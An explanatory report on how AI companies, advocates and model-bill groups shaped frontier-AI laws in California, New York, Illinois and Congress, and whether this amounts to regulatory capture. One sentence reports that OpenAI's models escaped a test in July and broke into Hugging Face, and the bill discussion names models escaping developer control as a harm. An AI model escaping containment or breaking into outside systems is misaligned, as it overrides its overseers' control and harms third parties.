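California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author," and an outside organization that brings the bill forward is its "sponsor." According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode Justice, a youth group now called Encode.

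The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan and test enough to give "reasonable assurance" that a model would not cause a catastrophe. The state could have sued a developer that did not meet these requirements, even if nobody had been hurt. A new agency, the Frontier Model Division, would have helped set the standards.

The trade groups opposed the whole approach. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) signed a coalition letter that called for national rules and noted that many of the groups' members had already made voluntary commitments to the White House.

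In July 2024 Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly's Appropriations Committee a seven-page letter offering to support the bill in return for a long list of amendments. Under the amendments, each company would publish whatever safety plan it thought best, and the state would act before any harm occurred only if there was a missing plan, a false statement or an imminent catastrophe. If a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share the liability. Anthropic called this liability rule the core of its proposal.

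A month later Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill was halfway between its own version and the original, and that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. OpenAI's lobbyists urged Newsom to veto it, according to Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (2026). He vetoed it in September, objecting that it regulated models based on size and cost rather than how people used them.

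### SB 53 and the companies' own documents

After the veto, Newsom set up a working group of academic experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. The California Legislature (2025) lists three organizations as the bill's "source": Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

Advocates and experts shaped SB 53, but its central duty, to write a safety plan, came from the companies. Senator Wiener's office said the bill codified voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. Anthropic had published its own safety plan in 2023, and its 2024 letter noted that the plans in SB 1047 were similar in spirit. In *Be It Enacted*, published on Hyperdimensional, the policy writer Dean Ball offers his own draft of a federal law and argues that requiring such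 plans is not a major burden, since most frontier developers already write them.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan, follow it and not lie about it. The final bill is close to what Anthropic had asked for a year earlier, with one large exception.

| Anthropic's request on SB 1047, July 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Companies decide what their safety plans contain | Companies decide |
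| No new state agency to set standards | Existing agencies receive the reports |
| 15 days to report an incident, up from 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| No whistleblower protection for contractors | Employees only |
| No duty on cloud companies to identify customers | No such duty |
| Exemption for national security operations | Exemption for lawful federal activity |
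| Shared liability if a poor plan contributes to a catastrophe | No such rule |

The law omits the request in Anthropic's letter that would have cost developers the most. Its other similarities to the letter do not prove that anyone worked from it, because other companies and trade groups wanted many of the same things, and the working group also favored transparency. Some of the changes also came late. The earlier version that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed already gave companies 15 days but still protected contractors.

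In its analysis of the final version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists how legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million, so the new maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's yearly revenue. They also let companies withhold from the public their risk assessments of models used only internally, although the state still receives summaries.

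Another concession barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models. Few cities have the staff to do so, so the clause probably had little practical effect on them. But much like the 2017 vehicle laws, it ruled out local regulation before cities had raised the issue.

These amendments are dated 5 September 2025. The committee heard the bill on 11 September, and the Assembly passed it 45 to 7 the next day. According to the analysis, some advocates might not have had time to update their positions. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress still opposed it, while CCIA, TechNet and the state chamber of commerce wanted more amendments. Newsom signed it later that month.

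### New York moves toward California's text

Assemblymember Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat who had worked as a software engineer, was the lead sponsor of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. It is less clear who drafted it, because New York's bills, unlike California's, don't list outside sponsors. New York's legislature passed the act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. That version would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

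New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will amend it afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul did this with the RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amendments removed much of what had made the act stricter than SB 53.

- The bar on releasing dangerous models is gone.
- So is an audit requirement, which NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says disappeared after months of negotiations "featuring heavy industry influence".
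- The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

New York now uses California's computing threshold for a frontier model (more than 10^26 operations in training), its revenue threshold and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Unlike California's law, New York's has no whistleblower protections and doesn't mention city rules, and its deadline for reporting incidents is shorter. New York also has an oversight office (Dunne, 2026).

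Two people on opposite sides attribute much of this to OpenAI. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told Politico that its lobbyists were particularly successful in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI had watered down the New York act by pressing Hochul to align it with California's. Both have reasons to exaggerate, since Lehane wants to look effective and Calvin's side lost the stronger version. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group engineered the governor's decisions, and Hochul's office did not comment. As with the robot bills, the matching text does not establish who shaped the laws.

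### OpenAI's template for the states

Under a plan it calls "reverse federalism", OpenAI would persuade several large states to pass matching laws, since Congress had failed to pass a national one. Lehane told Politico that he modeled the plan on the industry's success with data privacy, where lobbyists won nearly identical laws in many states. Privacy advocates disliked those laws, partly because they barred individuals from suing over violations.

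OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) names three elements that the company wants states to copy: published safety plans with risk assessments, incident reports, and independent audits. Lehane warns against "policy creep" beyond them. Nothing in the three state laws stops a fourth state from being stricter, but OpenAI is asking other states not to go further than those laws do.

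The Illinois bill that OpenAI first supported, SB 3444, was much friendlier to developers. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it in February 2026. It would have protected frontier developers from civil liability when somebody used their models to cause a catastrophe, defined as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of property damage. PPC Land (2026) reported in April that OpenAI had publicly backed the bill, though this doesn't show that OpenAI wrote it. PPC Land described the support as a shift from fighting restrictive bills to promoting a permissive one.

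Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261. It would have required safety and child protection plans and made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress, according to Fortune (2026). Experts told the magazine that the bill OpenAI supported was unlikely to pass.

Both companies then supported a third bill, SB 315, which copied most of the California and New York rules and added annual audits by independent firms. It passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it, according to the Daily Herald. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. OpenAI wrote in a Daily Herald opinion piece that it appreciated the chance to engage with policymakers "as the bill took shape". The NYU center says Illinois faced fierce lobbying from the rest of the technology industry.

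The audits were a concession by OpenAI. Calvin told Politico that he had expected the company to push for a law without them and was pleasantly surprised. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Michigan Republican, had already proposed them for her state in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment reported, and CSIS counts her bill among several that follow the same broad approach.

The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects that nobody can yet audit these companies credibly. The concern about audit quality is fair, but the audits do not start until January 2028, and few firms would train auditors before a law created the demand.

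SB 315 also reserves regulation of frontier models to the state, using a clause of the Illinois constitution that lets the legislature take a subject away from home-rule cities. Like the privacy laws Lehane admired, it gives individuals no right to sue. Lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026). Developers are unlikely to give up that much of the market, so they will probably follow these rules everywhere.

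OpenAI was still changing its position in the fall. On 9 September it endorsed four more California bills, including one on independent risk assessments and another on standards for auditors. Forkast (2026) links the change to the July incident in which the company's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

### ALEC and the right to compute

ALEC's AI bills are mostly meant to limit regulation. The *State AI Policy Toolkit* (2026), published by ALEC, says that members of ALEC's communications and technology task force developed and vetted the bills. ALEC adopted four in two years, starting with the Model State Artificial Intelligence Act in 2024.

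The most ambitious of these bills is the Right to Compute Act, which treats owning and using computing technology as an extension of property and free expression. Under the bill, a government must show that any restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. American courts apply a similar test to laws that burden constitutional rights, and many of those laws fail it.

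Montana was the first state to pass such an act, SB 212, which became law in April 2025. Gizmodo called it nearly identical to ALEC's model. The first recital in the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), about the benefits of computing innovation, shares 23 consecutive words with the opening of ALEC's version.

ALEC seems to have copied Montana's act. Power 107's *ALEC urges states to adopt ‘light-touch’ AI regulation* describes ALEC's act as modeled on Montana's. The State Policy Network, which promotes these laws, credits the Montana act to its sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, and to the Frontier Institute, a policy group in the state. ALEC then offered the text to other states. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* says that the New Hampshire bill builds on ALEC's model.

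Critics told Gizmodo that these laws could mainly help large companies by making it harder for states and cities to regulate AI projects. The effect is likely to be greater on cities than on state legislatures. Montana's legislature can still regulate AI, because one legislature generally cannot stop a later one from changing an ordinary statute, but Montana cities and state agencies have to meet the act's test. The act does impose one safeguard, a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that an AI system controls.

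### The bill Anthropic sent to Congress

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both published proposals for a federal law. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a nonprofit policy group, annotated OpenAI's and found that it specified preemption far more fully than the tests, thresholds and assessors needed to make the system work. Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's document and compared its proposed testing to that of the Federal Aviation Administration. It also asked Congress not to block state laws unless there was a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

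On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating on Capitol Hill. The company confirmed this the same day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

Under Anthropic's leaked draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to prove its case in federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Outside evaluators would check the developers, who could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

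| | FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers | Licensed outside organizations | Evaluators who register and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |
| State rules it overrides | Risk transparency, audits, incident reports | The same, plus state suspensions of a model over catastrophic risk |
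| State rules it leaves alone | Consumer protection, protection of minors | Child safety, civil rights and others |

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) makes the fullest case against the draft. Unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits, as Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI pointed out. The court would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm of blocking a model for the developer, its users and the public. Calvin noted that nothing in the draft required the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court to block a model than it is under existing law.

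The draft would also have left only Congress able to tighten the rules, because Commerce could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, and state laws would have been overridden. This fits poorly with the aviation comparison, since the Federal Aviation Administration writes the standards that aircraft must meet. It fits better with Anthropic's 2024 letter, in which the company objected to letting a California agency define standards while the science was young.

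Hashim accepted that the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on companies' security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that federal policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill and that the company had shared the text with a few congressional offices. He said the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and that a revision would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down. He noted that the draft preserved state liability and whistleblower laws. Its risk thresholds came from California law, he said, but he conceded that it was probably time to reconsider them.

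Cimino defended the court hearing as protection against abuse of a substantial power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this defense and answers that some AI accidents cannot be undone, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue in court afterward. The risk of abuse is real, and Hashim himself describes Anthropic as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But a prompt court hearing after a suspension would also guard against abuse, without leaving a dangerous model available during the case.

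In early December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that some congressional offices had asked for the text. He said that he had not read it himself and that his team had gone beyond its task (EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026)). Cimino also said that the request came from Congress. Congressional offices that lack the staff to write a technical bill asked a company for one, much as state legislators do.

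### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their executives also spend money to influence elections, mostly through super PACs. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Leading the Future is the largest super PAC on the industry's side. When it started in August 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

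Leading the Future had spent well over $1 million by May 2026 to defeat Bores, the RAISE Act's lead sponsor, who was running for Congress. Super PACs backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten races for the California legislature, according to Politico. That averages about $1 million a race, several hundred times what GM gave the Illinois and Tennessee legislators who sponsored its bills in 2017.

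The RAISE Act was already law and the campaign against Bores, its sponsor, could not repeal it, so the campaign was more plausibly meant to warn other legislators that sponsoring such a bill might hurt them politically. That effect is hard to measure because a legislator who decides not to introduce a bill leaves no record, and any one race can be won or lost for many reasons. The donors' interests also don't fully match their companies' positions. Brockman was funding the campaign while OpenAI was promoting the amended act as a model for other states.

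### Is this regulatory capture?

"Regulatory capture" means regulation that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense. AI companies face two opposite accusations of it. In October 2025, David Sacks of the White House accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get rules that would hurt smaller companies. Safety advocates accuse AI companies of weakening rules that would bind them.

In 2024 Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 AI policy experts for "How Do AI Companies 'Fine-Tune' Policy?", asking what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy and how companies might achieve it. The experts worried mainly about missing or weak regulation, or regulation that favored some goals over others. Agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems policymakers discuss, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, and capture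 of academic research, for example through funding, in 10.

The interviews show how 17 experts thought influence worked, but they cannot show how often it succeeds, and the researchers did not trace changes in particular bills. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in their book *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). A researcher has to define the public interest in a way that others can dispute, then show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest and that the industry intentionally caused the move.

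SB 53 meets part of this test. The committee's analysis documents a shift toward the industry and attributes it to opponents' concerns. Whether the shift hurt the public is debatable. Dropping the audits removed the only outside check on whether companies follow their plans, but a bill that kept them might have been vetoed, as SB 1047 was. Sacks's version of capture doesn't fit the state laws well, because their heavier duties don't apply to small developers, which gives those developers a relative advantage.

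The usual defense of company involvement is that developers know things legislators need. Anthropic told California's legislators that it had spent months writing its own safety plan and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the plan to a product. It also spotted wording in SB 1047 that could have stopped outsiders from testing a model until somebody had already tested it. A legislative lawyer could easily have missed that mistake, and fixing it helped more than just developers. Legislators would lose this kind of help if they refused to talk to companies.

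Technical knowledge is less relevant to other questions in these bills, such as how many deaths count as a catastrophe, who pays for the damage, and whether a state may act when Congress does not. The companies have no special authority on these questions, but they have a strong interest in the answers.

Even AI companies' practical claims need checking. In 2024 Anthropic said that a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would probably distract the people responding to them. New York and Illinois later chose that deadline, and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Anthropic's own federal draft gave evaluators 72 hours to report an imminent risk.
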